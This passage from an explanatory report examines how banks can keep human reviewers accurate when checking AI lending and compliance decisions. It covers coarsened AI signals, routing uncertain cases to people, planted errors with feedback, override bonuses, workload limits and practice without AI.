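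The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues had knowledge of their own to add and could look things up. Their accuracy was about the same whether they saw the AI's exact probability (72.3%) or one of three levels, like a traffic light (72.5%).

Some American mortgage lenders already receive simplified signals. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that the underwriting systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer". Nobody has shown whether coarsening these signals still works after months of use. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated that matching the signal to each specialist's past decisions would add another 2.5 points. They planned a test with 200 to 300 loan staff, registered as *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025). The registry entry, last updated in May 2025, lists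 no results.

### Sending people only the cases they can improve

If the AI is better than the reviewer at some cases and worse at others, the firm can let the AI decide the ones it is sure about and give people the rest. In the second round of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had each participant judge eight statements under each of five arrangements:

| Who decides | What people see from the AI | Accuracy |
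|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | One of three levels | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | The exact probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Only the average for the remaining statements | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | The exact probability | 74.9% |

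The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. People improved on that only when they kept to the cases where the AI was unsure. Showing them the AI's probability on those cases added 0.2 points, which could be chance.

If the AI's advice adds little on uncertain cases, a bank could hide it from officers with almost no loss of accuracy. Officers would then have to form their own view of every file they received, which would keep them in practice and leave a record of their unaided judgement.

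This arrangement should help for longer than a warning would, because nobody has to stay alert while approving easy cases. The benefit depends on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy, which a lender can check against past loans. The lender would still have to recheck a random sample of the automated decisions, since a recession or a new kind of fraud could make the model wrong even when its confidence score is high.

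Sorting cases can also raise legal problems. Wells Fargo faces a class action alleging that its credit-scoring algorithm breaks fair-lending laws. According to Dreyfuss and Hoong, the bank argues in its defence that the algorithm only sorts applicants by risk, so that more experienced staff handle the riskier ones.

### Planting errors and telling people what they missed

Seeded errors can improve checking as well as measure it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews research which found that people inspect fewer objects when their target is rare. Planted targets make it seem less rare. In the eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, people found 76% of real targets when the researchers mixed in planted ones, up from 68% without them. False alarms didn't rise significantly, so people hadn't simply become more willing to report a target.

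Becker and colleagues cite studies in which several other remedies failed. People still missed rare targets after researchers made them wait before answering, split the display in half or showed them which parts they hadn't looked at. Waiting failed in these studies, which is another reason to doubt that an on-screen delay would do much for an analyst whose alerts are nearly all harmless.

Planted targets mainly help people find other targets of the same kind. In one experiment, people searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, people got no better at finding the other one. The eye-tracking results suggest this was because people looked first at shapes that resembled the usual planted letter and didn't inspect more of the display. A bank would therefore need to plant many kinds of error.

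Planted cases are more useful when people are told what they missed. With this feedback, people improved on both target letters, rather than only on the one that made up 80% of the planted targets. The bank should probably give instant feedback only on the planted cases, because feedback on every image made results worse in the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled.

The only evidence from long-term use comes from airports. Becker and colleagues cite a study of threat image projection, which inserts fake threats into the X-ray images screeners check. Detection rates rose at airports that had adopted it, compared with airports that hadn't, and screeners said the fake threats made the work more engaging. However, the airports may have differed in other ways, and much of the performance data is classified.

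Staff can still cheat if they learn to recognise the planted cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues studied airport images of bags and found that the flaws that could give a test away were less common when the bag was cluttered or the threat lay beneath other items. This suggests planting errors in complicated files rather than clean ones, and altering real past cases rather than inventing new ones.

The planted cases also take time. If an analyst spends half an hour on each alert, nine planted alerts a month take four and a half hours. Someone also has to write them, and remove them before a false suspicion reaches the authorities or a false all-clear ends up on a customer's record.

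### Paying for correct overrides

Planted errors also offer a way around the problem that accuracy bonuses become unaffordable as the AI improves. In the earlier example, the AI erred once in 1,000 cases, so the bank had to pay an analyst at least £5,000 per correct decision to make £5 worth of effort worthwhile.

Suppose a bank plants errors in 2% of a reviewer's files and pays him £250 for each one he catches. Checking a file then earns him an average of £5 (2% of £250), which just covers his effort. Over 1,000 files the bonuses total £5,000, however accurate the AI becomes. The scheme works only if he can't tell the planted errors from real ones.

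A bonus for catches alone would encourage him to override everything. The bank therefore also needs files in which it knows the AI is right, and should deduct something when he overrides those. If he gains R for a correct override and loses D for a needless one, overriding pays when he thinks the chance that the AI is wrong is above

D / (R + D)

If a reviewer receives £250 for a correct override and loses £50 for a needless one, he should override when he thinks the chance that the AI is wrong is above one in six. These amounts suit a bank for which a missed error costs five times as much as a needless override.

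A target for the number of overrides has no such protection, because a reviewer who is short of the target can meet it by making overrides she doubts are right.

Nobody seems to have tested a scheme like this in a bank. The closest evidence is Shaw and Nave's experiment, in which a small payment and immediate feedback roughly doubled how often people overrode wrong answers and did not make them reject more correct ones. At the Chinese lender, a bonus rule based partly on defaults had more mixed results.

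### Enough time, and regular practice without AI

The overloaded analyst in the earlier example could check every alert if the bank capped his queue at 16 a day instead of 20, but the bank would then need 25% more analysts to handle the same number of alerts.

Research gives little guidance on how long people can check carefully before they need a break. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) counted 608 studies of how attention declines during monitoring, only four of them in real jobs. In one, radar operators looking for submarines got worse after 30 minutes, and those looking for aircraft after 45. In another, 16 radar operators showed no decline. Radar work doesn't involve much reading, so a bank would have to find its own limit, for example by comparing how many planted errors its analysts catch early and late in a shift.

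Regular work without AI is the obvious protection against skill erosion, but it lowers accuracy in the short term. Without AI, the loan specialists' accuracy was two to six points lower, depending on which score they would otherwise have seen, and the fact-checkers' was about three and a half points lower. If reviewers handled a tenth of their cases without AI, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The bank could avoid even that loss by showing reviewers the AI's answer after they had decided and letting them change their minds.

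Whether such practice preserves skills is unknown. De Jong notes that even studies that follow people over time measure how they rely on AI, not whether they can still reason without it. Prompts to think harder may be a poor substitute, because an analyst who reflects only when prompted may stop when the software changes. De Jong also suggests that novices have more to gain from working without the AI's answer, while experts may just find it tedious.

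### What suits lending and what suits compliance

A lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid, so it can test whether the AI's probabilities are accurate and, where the law allows, let the AI decide the clear cases. Officers' time is then best spent on applicants the AI has little data about and those whose files contain something a phone call could explain. The officer should make the call, write down what she learned and decide before she sees the AI's score. She then needs the exact score to judge whether what she learned is enough to change the decision. Staff who only read the same file as the AI would probably do better if they were told only whether the score is above or below the lender's threshold.

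Old loans make good test files for lenders, because the bank already knows how they turned out, though they leave out everyone it refused.

A compliance team can't safely copy the lender's approach. Without outcomes for its cleared alerts, it can't tell whether the alerts the AI rates "low risk" really are, and letting the AI close them could hide the AI's worst mistakes. Showing reviewers a simple verdict is no safer, since Bono's security analysts were shown one and missed many threats the AI had wrongly cleared.

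Seeded errors suit compliance better than any other safeguard researchers have tested, because they supply the feedback that the work lacks. The bank could build them from past cases that led to convictions, changing the names and amounts, and include some in which the AI's summary leaves out an account. It should show the transactions on the same screen as the summary and limit the queue so that analysts have time to read them. It could also give analysts a random sample of low-risk alerts each week, without a summary or risk rating, and compare their decisions with the AI's. Where the two disagreed, a colleague could investigate the customer in full. This might be the bank's only chance to discover a kind of laundering that neither its AI nor its seeded cases had covered.
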